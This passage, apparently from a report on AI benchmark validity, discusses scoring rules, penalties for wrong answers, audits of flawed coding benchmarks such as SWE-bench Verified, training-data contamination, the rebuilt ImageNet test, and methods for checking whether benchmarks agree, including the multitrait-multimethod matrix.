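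Exact matching can therefore create a jump, but a jump may have other causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump by using a continuous score where possible, trying different prompts, and looking for progress inside the model before the visible rise.

### Software tests and model judges

Exact matching doesn't work for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, therefore runs tests that the model has not seen. The model receives a real problem report from an open-source project and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that solves the problem. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass on the old code and check that the change hasn't broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

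Such tests can reject a correct repair or accept an incomplete one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that incorrect repairs could pass on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of the benchmark. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A project's maintainers might also refuse even a correct repair.

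Benchmark builders increasingly use a language model to judge essays or advice. The judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but its accuracy varies by subject, so Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether it agrees with human graders and with its own earlier verdicts. The judge's instructions also help define what counts as an error. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, generic advice about digitising business records could pass with little more than a suggestion to consult a professional, while the criteria for some medical questions were exacting. A model's safety score on AIR-Bench therefore depends partly on which questions came with strict instructions.

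### Penalties for wrong answers

Wrong answers and blank ones lower accuracy equally. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while model B answers 60, gets 55 right and leaves the other 40 blank. Model A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 55%, even though it gave 40 wrong answers and model B gave only 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
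| Unanswered | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Score with one point off per error | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores higher if each error loses a point. If each error loses $k$ points, A scores $0.60 - 0.40k$ and B scores $0.55 - 0.05k$, which are equal when $k = 1/7$. B is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good.

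The penalty also determines when guessing pays. A model that has probability $p$ of being right gains $p - k(1-p)$ on average by answering and 0 by leaving the question blank, so it should answer only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has some chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a nine-point penalty, only when it is more than 90% sure. Accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so developers who train models to do well on benchmarks that use it have little reason to teach them to admit ignorance.

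The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports wrong guesses separately, so readers can decide how much they matter. On its AA-Omniscience test, the "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Model A would have a rate of 100%, and model B, with 5 wrong answers out of 45 such questions, a rate of 11%. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The rate has to be reported alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0.

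Neither accuracy nor a fixed penalty reflects the size of a mistake. In a 2016 competition, statisticians wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. For *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 programs. Three did not run. Of the 17 that ran, eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranked human entries, but two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large.

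If the only test were whether a program ran and returned an estimate, 17 of the 20 would have passed. Measured error size also depends on the summary statistic. The 17 programs had a mean error of about 19 billion standard deviations and a median error below 3.1. The study covers a single task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is poor evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

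### Audits of answer keys and scorers

A builder may choose a sensible rule and still apply it badly. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench shows how hard this is to prevent. OpenAI knew that some of the original tests rejected correct repairs, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems, and developers began to report scores on it when they released models.

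In February 2026, the company stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

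- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The auditors deliberately picked hard problems, and faulty tests are one reason a problem is hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the audit didn't examine the 362 that o3 solved consistently. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the benchmark could detect almost no further improvement because the best models had already reached 80.9%.

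Some models could pass faulty tests, however, because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes for Django, the software being changed. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. The faulty tests made the effect of this contamination worse, because a model that had memorized the original repair could supply details that a better programmer couldn't have known.

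OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review classed 27.4% of all 731 tasks as broken and the engineers' review classed 34.1%, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

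The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up roughly a tenth of the benchmark. So the errors didn't all lower scores, and adding the broken share back to a score wouldn't correct it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score for any cleaner subset.

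Reviewing every item this closely is too expensive for a benchmark such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Truong and colleagues use the models' own answers to choose which items to review. They start from the assumption that a total score summarises a single ability. If $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, $z_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, this assumption leads to the Rasch model:

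$$P(\text{model } i \text{ gets item } j \text{ right}) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$$

A more able model then has a better chance on every item, so success on one item cannot correlate negatively with success on another. An item that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right is suspicious. One such item in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K asked for the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The scorer accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to the cent.

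Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each. On the benchmark where it worked best, reviewers confirmed faults in 84% of those items. Because reviewers saw only the most suspicious items, this figure measures how well the method finds faults, not how common faults are. In GSM8K, earlier researchers had marked 88 of 997 questions as faulty, and the reviewer found 16 more. The earlier clean-up had moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second, so a small share of faulty items can change a ranking when most models score close to the maximum.

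The search may flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest, and it can't assess a question that every model fails, because there is no correlation to examine. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored by the public leaderboard HELM. About 30 were faulty. In roughly 28 of those, the scoring marked correct answers wrong; one had a wrong answer key and one was ambiguous. When o1 called a question faulty, people agreed 98% of the time. An auditor reading only the questions and the answer key would have missed nearly all of these faults.

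Zhu and colleagues examined benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with a checklist that distinguishes two requirements. A benchmark has outcome validity if the scorer reports success exactly when the agent has done the task, and task validity if an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability in question. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in outcome validity and seven in task validity. The researchers ran experiments to confirm the faults and measure their effects. Some scorers passed work that did not do the task, and on KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, this raised the measured success rate by about 31 percentage points. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, by contrast, 13 of 46 problems had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

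The ten benchmarks were chosen for their popularity and variety, so they can't show how common such faults are in general, but they include several that developers quote when releasing models. The checklist is also useful when building a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues used it on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 points. In October 2026, *Automating ML for Science* applied the checklist to its own benchmark for scientific research. A separate agent computes the scores, so that the agent under test cannot grade itself, and the paper names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the benchmark's main gap.

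Auditors can show that a score is wrong by comparing the scorer's verdict with what the model did, but this doesn't show that the corrected score is useful. If they fixed every fault in a number-sequence benchmark, its scores would be accurate counts of the sequences each model continued, but a firm looking for a bookkeeping model still wouldn't know which one to choose. Finding out whether repaired benchmarks predict other results better requires a different kind of study.

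### WeatherBench and the cost of a bad forecast

Weather forecasting has well-established scoring rules and good data, but the right rule still depends on how people use the forecast. WeatherBench compares global forecasts with a detailed reconstruction of past weather, using measures that the World Meteorological Organization endorses. GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat HRES, a leading physics-based system, on several of these measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether an energy company could conclude that GraphCast is the better choice.

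Averaging errors can reward vague forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, and the other will be calm. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 30 in both towns, so the squared errors total 1,800 and the long-run average is 900. A forecaster who predicts 15 for both towns is always off by 15 in each, for a total squared error of 450. The second forecaster has half the squared error but never predicts a storm. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that GraphCast's longer-range forecasts are often blurred in this way, and that WeatherBench's standard measures often penalise errors on rare, damaging events too lightly.

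Squared error can be the right choice elsewhere. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge used it because they wanted to identify families whose lives turned out very differently from the predictions, and squaring gives large errors extra weight.

An energy company also has to consider the direction of an error. If it overestimates sunshine, it may have too little backup power and risk a blackout. If it underestimates sunshine, it wastes some fuel. Suppose a missing unit of power costs ten times as much as a surplus unit. A forecast that is always 2 units too high then costs 20, while one that is always 3 units too low costs 3, despite its larger error. Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest that energy planners use a measure that penalises overestimates of solar radiation more heavily. WeatherBench allows this because users can define their own measures.

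They call the general requirement consequential validity. The definition of error has to reflect the practical and ethical consequences of decisions based on the score, and the test conditions have to resemble those of the application. A new error measure cannot meet all of these requirements for GraphCast, because energy planners need to know how uncertain a forecast is and GraphCast provides only a single prediction. WeatherBench also supplies models with past data that physical models have cleaned up, while a company forecasting tomorrow's weather may have to work with noisier and less complete measurements.

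## Whether a rebuilt test gives the same result

A result may depend on which items the builder happened to collect, even if the scoring rule is sensible. The strictest way to study concurrent validity is to build a second test of the same task by the same procedure, run the same models on both tests and compare the results.

### The ImageNet rebuild

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning models on both original test sets for almost a decade, so the models might have come to fit those particular pictures.

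For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the original builders had found pictures, and took only photographs from about the same years. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates for a class and asked them to select the ones that belonged. At least ten workers saw each picture. The grids included pictures from the original test, so the researchers could estimate how often workers selected those. For each class, they drew ten new pictures with selection rates similar to those of the original pictures and checked them by hand, which gave a test of 10,000 pictures.

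Every model did worse on the rebuilt test. First-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. With five guesses allowed, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly what the competition's winners had scored five years earlier. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as this selection from more than 60 models shows.

| Model | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test | Rank, old test | Rank, new test |
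|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each new score has a margin of error of about one point, so the changes in rank among the top models mean little. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the models kept their order about as well.

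### Why the scores fell and the ranking held

Chance can't explain a fall of 11 points when the margin is about one. Overfitting to the old pictures is a more plausible explanation, but it predicts that later models, which had benefited from more years of tuning, would lose the most. They lost slightly less. In percentage points, the ImageNet results lie close to the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

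A model that scores 60% on the old test scores about 46% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% scores about 69%. The 20-point lead grows to about 22 points. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new test by the same amount.

Their leading explanation is that the new pictures were somehow harder, despite the effort to match them. To see how much the choice of pictures matters, they built two more tests from the same pool of candidates.

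| How they chose ten pictures per class | Average share of workers who selected the picture | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Draw from pictures that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three tests contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy differs between them by about 14 points, which is about as much as it varies among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A score such as "83% on ImageNet" therefore depends partly on how the test's builders filtered their pictures.

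But the selection rates don't fully explain the original drop. Workers selected the old pictures 71% of the time and the matched new ones 73% of the time, so by this measure the new test should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues don't determine what made it harder for the models, but they suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

They also show how a change in difficulty could lower every score without reordering the models. As in the Rasch model that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items, each model $j$ has a single skill level $s_j$ and each picture a difficulty $\tau$. The model classifies the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

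$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Suppose two models have skills of 2 and 1, and $\sigma^2 = 3$, so the denominator is 2. On a test with average difficulty 0, they score 84% and 69%. If the average difficulty rises to 1, they score 69% and 50%. Both scores fall sharply, but the more skilled model still leads, as it would at any other average difficulty.

Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that one number describes each model's skill. When models have different strengths, their ranking can depend on the mix of items. Rebuilding the test by the same method keeps that mix roughly constant, which makes the ranking more likely to stay the same.

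### Hardt's case for rankings

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main thing benchmarks can establish. He writes that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings do to a surprising degree. One of his examples is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

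In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Hardt called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." According to his essay, statistical theory required researchers to lock test sets away, but they put them online and tuned their models against them for years. Recht and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why this did so little damage. The first, from earlier work by Hardt and Avrim Blum, is that each attempt reveals little about the test set if researchers react only to clear improvements on the best result so far. The second is that standard training methods produce fairly similar models, which leaves less room to pick one that happens to suit the test.

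A ranking is enough for an engineer choosing which of two designs to develop further, but a hospital can't learn from it whether the better design is accurate enough to use.

Hardt thinks the argument doesn't hold for language models, for three reasons. The most important is that the models aren't equally prepared for the test. ImageNet models all learned from the same training pictures, but language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material resembling the test.

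Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. Hardt compares this to an election, where no way of combining votes is perfect, and notes that adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by win rate, the share of rival models a model beats, averaged over tasks. Model A beats model B on one task and loses to it on two, so B leads by 67% to 33%. Then two weak models join. On the first task they beat B but lose to A, and on the other two they lose to both. A's win rates on the three tasks are now 100%, 67% and 67%, for an average of 78%. B's are 0%, 100% and 100%, so its average stays at 67% and it falls behind A, although neither model's answers have changed.

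Hardt also worries that models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them. Researchers can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own output. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Hardt proposes to correct for unequal preparation by training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports an experiment with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When the researchers tested the models as released, rankings on one benchmark were a poor guide to rankings on another. After identical extra training, they were a good guide. This is good evidence that preparation had distorted the original rankings. The new rankings show which model is the best starting point for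 further training, but a customer who will use a model as sold still needs to know how it performs in that state.

### Coaching and remembered answers

Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching, a form of unequal preparation, using a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's intellectual work in school, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If coaching raises the score but improves only test-taking, the test has poor validity as such a measure.

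For a language model, the equivalent of good coaching might be training on thousands of new word problems, which makes the model better at both the benchmark GSM8K and working out a customer's bill. Training on GSM8K's own answers, a form of contamination, would raise the score without helping the customer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", in which developers train a model using what they know about the kind of task it will be tested on. They don't consider this malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of such training.

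A fresh test can expose remembered answers because nobody has trained on its items. Suppose a model remembers a share $m$ of the old items and gets a share $p$ of the others right. Its score on the old test is

$$m + (1-m)p$$

If a model has memorized 20% of the test items ($m = 0.20$) and answers 70% of the rest correctly ($p = 0.70$), it scores 76%. A second model that has memorized none of the items and has $p = 0.74$ scores 74%, so the contaminated model ranks higher. On fresh items of equal difficulty, the ranking reverses because the contaminated model scores 70% and the second model still scores 74%.

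In practice, new items are rarely as difficult as the old ones, and the ImageNet rebuild shows how large the difference can be even when researchers try hard to avoid it. A fall in one model's score is therefore weak evidence of contamination, and comparing falls across models is more informative. If the greater difficulty alone lowers each model's score by 10 points, the rival in the example drops by 10 points and the contaminated model by 16, because it also loses the 6 points it had gained by memorizing the old items. This comparison works best when at least one model can't have seen the old items, for example because its training ended before they were published.

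Researchers also can't tell from a fresh test whether coaching was too narrow. A model trained only on word problems in GSM8K's style will do well on new problems in that style. To find out whether the training improved its mathematics more generally, researchers need a different kind of measure, such as the schoolwork Gulliksen looked at.

Replacing a test with a different one reveals less about contamination than rebuilding it. When the AI company Hugging Face introduced a new set of benchmarks for its public leaderboard, some models moved by up to 50 places. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* gives overfitting or contamination as the most likely cause. But the new benchmarks also tested different things, and 50 places may not be a large move on a leaderboard that had evaluated more than 7,500 models.

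### A reworded version of MMLU

Rewording the old items takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the required knowledge roughly the same. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took about 100 questions from six subjects in MMLU and had GPT-4o write two versions of each: a paraphrased version in entirely different words, and an indirect version that replaced the names of people or things with descriptions of them. They then tested six models, all now well behind the best models.

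| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average score fell by 5.1 points with paraphrased questions and by 7.0 points with indirect ones. The indirect questions did not change the models' ranking, but with the paraphrased ones GPT-4o rose from fourth to second, and Qwen3's lead over GPT-4o shrank from about 24 points to 2.

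Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. That may be true of Qwen3 and Llama, which lost around 14 points on both versions, but the experiment has several weaknesses. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. GPT-4o wrote the new wording and improved most on the paraphrased questions, perhaps because the phrasing suited it. For indirect questions, the model also has to work out who or what the description refers to. The average fall on these questions is uncertain too, because the paper's breakdown by subject puts it at 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

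DeepSeek-R1's result is probably an error. The model scored close to the 25% that guessing would produce on four-option questions, yet it came second on the cleaned-up version of GSM8K. The researchers suggest an unusual kind of memorisation as the cause, but a simpler possibility is that their scorer failed to find the final answer in the model's long reasoning.

The researchers also looked for contamination more directly. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% online in similar wording, together with the answer. They then hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked the models to restore it, which flagged 72.5% of questions on average. That figure is much less convincing than the web search result, because it includes cases in which a model restored one missing word, which a fluent reader can often do from context. Models reproduced a hidden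 wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memory, though some options are also easy to guess.

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, look for scores that rise when they should fall. They had one copy of a model pass each of 100 multiple-choice questions to a second copy, which answered it. In the control condition, the first copy passed on the question as completely as possible. In the other conditions, one or more copies deleted some of the information, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant material. If the benchmark is clean, these damaged versions should not lead to better answers than the control, but for several models they did. Song and colleagues conclude that the fragments together reactivated memories of the test.

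This conclusion depends on whether the damaged versions contained any other help. Several copies had worked on the question instead of one, and a copy that recognises the solution can easily hint at it while rewriting the question. The result is a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but it would be stronger evidence of contamination if a model's score dropped more on fresh items than the scores of uncontaminated models do.

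### How to run an agreement test

Developers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models. They found that whether two benchmarks appear to agree can depend heavily on three choices that researchers often make arbitrarily.

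The choice of reference benchmark can change the result. The instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although researchers regard both as measures of similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging models' win rates across all suitable benchmarks to form one reference, which reduces the influence of any one unusual benchmark. But the earlier example of models A and B shows that an average win rate can depend on which weak models are included, so researchers should check that the result holds when they leave some of them out.

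The choice of models matters at least as much. With small sets of models, the correlation between the same two benchmarks varied widely. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the set. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range of quality. But a wide range has a drawback, because benchmarks agree more easily on which models are weak than on which strong model is best.

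The reworded MMLU test shows the effect. On the paraphrased questions, the original top four came first, third, fourth and second. Their squared rank differences add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation for these four is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.40$$

GPT-4o mini came fifth on both versions and DeepSeek-R1 sixth. Adding them introduces no new disagreement, but the denominator grows.

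| Models included | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Top four | 0.40 |
| Top four and GPT-4o mini | 0.70 |
| All six | 0.83 |
| All six and four hypothetical models that come seventh to tenth on both | 0.96 |

The two versions differ on the top four as much in the last row as in the first. Part of the rise comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose score is probably an error. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting agreement within smaller groups of neighbouring models, such as sets of five or ten. A buyer choosing between the leading models needs the figure for those models.

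The remaining choice is which correlation measure to use and what value counts as high. Perlitz and colleagues mostly use Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, but they agree on 8 of the 10 pairs, so $\tau = 0.6$. A researcher who requires 0.7 would therefore find agreement with Spearman's measure but not with Kendall's. Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's in Perlitz and colleagues' data. Yet an earlier study had applied the same threshold of 0.8 to both rank and score correlations.

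Perlitz and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds with a comparison to other benchmarks. They accept a new benchmark unless its agreement with the reference is more than one standard deviation below the average for the others. This accounts for how common high correlations are. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* reports uniformly high ones across 89 benchmarks and 32 models. But the rule is lenient, because if the correlations are normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks pass, however good or bad the group is as a whole.

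Applying all their recommendations together reduced the standard deviation of the correlation over repeated tests from 0.31 to 0.10. Even so, a low correlation may mean either that the benchmarks measure different things or that one of them is too noisy. If scores on each of two tests correlate only 0.8 with scores on a repeat of the same test, the two tests will correlate at about 0.8 even when they measure the same thing. Researchers should therefore estimate each benchmark's reliability before interpreting a low correlation between them.

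*EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether language models can build cheaper versions of existing benchmarks. The builder can query only some models during construction, and the researchers separately check whether the new version ranks the other models correctly. Without this check, a builder could pick items that happen to reproduce the known ranking.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compares the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on 33 real changes. Before running the benchmark, the researchers set most of their criteria for agreement, including a rank correlation of at least 0.6. The correlation was 0.92. It was at least 0.90 whichever model they left out, and at least 0.73 whichever source of data they left out. After seeing the benchmark results, they added a check that excluded changes the models recognised,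 which gave a correlation of 0.83. However, the 95% interval for the 0.92 correlation extends down to 0.50, and the evidence that the models differed at all on the real changes was weak ($p = 0.07$).

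## Whether benchmarks of the same ability agree

A rebuilt test such as the new ImageNet follows the original procedure, so it can't reveal a fault in that procedure. Researchers can look for such faults by comparing benchmarks that different teams built for the same ability. If two reasoning benchmarks rank models alike, this suggests that both measure reasoning only if they agree less with tests of other abilities. If the two correlate 0.75, and each also correlates 0.75 with a quiz on capital cities, their agreement shows only that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others.

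Suppose MATH scores correlate with FrontierMath scores no better than with scores on a history quiz. Ryan Kearns argues in his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the data would then give no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from general success on benchmarks. Researchers therefore need both convergent evidence, which shows that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant evidence, which shows that tests of different abilities agree less.

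### The trait-method matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed psychologists how to collect both kinds of evidence at once. They observed that every test combines a trait with a method. A score on a multiple-choice reasoning test depends partly on reasoning and partly on how the test-taker handles multiple-choice questions. If two such tests agree, the cause could be the shared trait or the shared method. To find out which, an investigator has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every test with every other.

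Campbell and Fiske illustrate the method with invented figures for three traits and three methods. The table below shows four of their nine tests, relabelled as benchmarks. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between a test and a repeat of the same test.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
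| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.89) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

They look for four things in such a matrix:

1. Tests of one trait by different methods correlate substantially. Here both of these correlations are 0.57. This is the convergent evidence, and the remaining requirements supply the discriminant evidence.
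2. Those correlations exceed the ones between tests that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.22 here.
3. They also exceed the correlations between tests of different traits by the same method. The multiple-choice tests just pass, since 0.57 is above 0.51. The written tests fail, because reasoning and knowledge correlate 0.68 when both use written answers.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. If reasoning is closer to knowledge than to politeness on multiple-choice tests, it should be closer on written tests too.

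Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second requirement, even though it may seem too obvious to state. In most of the studies they collected, the method influenced scores more than the trait did.

A test can also fail because it agrees too well with a test of a different ability. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other, but 0.36 with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The data therefore did not support the idea that social intelligence was a separate ability.

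In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people took a verbal test and a pictorial test on each of two subjects, mechanical facts and electrical facts. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor common to all four tests accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items for 21.5% and the subject for 11.5%. Campbell and Fiske call this general factor uninterpretable. It could be a practical ability that helps with both subjects, but it could equally be experience with multiple-choice questions or willingness to make an effort on tests, since all four tests shared those demands. Only methods and traits that differed more from each other could show which explanation is right.

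Two tests of a trait can disagree for three reasons: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Discriminant evidence is also never complete, because an investigator can show that a trait differs from two or three others but not from every other trait.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models came from 31 families and included very small ones as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash.

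The researchers first had to decide which benchmarks claim to measure the same thing, which is difficult because the papers that introduce benchmarks are often vague about what they measure. For benchmarks on the HELM leaderboard, they used HELM's own categories where these existed, and they grouped the rest by phrases in the original papers. For example, they labelled both a dataset for "content safety" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" as "safety detection". This gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels (refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). The labels are broad. "Reasoning" covers school mathematics, logic puzzles from law-school entrance exams, and deciding whether two database entries refer to the same thing.

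Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model led the middle-ranked model by less than 5% of the possible range, so the ranking meant little. On the other four, scores depended heavily on whether models gave their answers in the expected form. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to answer in one word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

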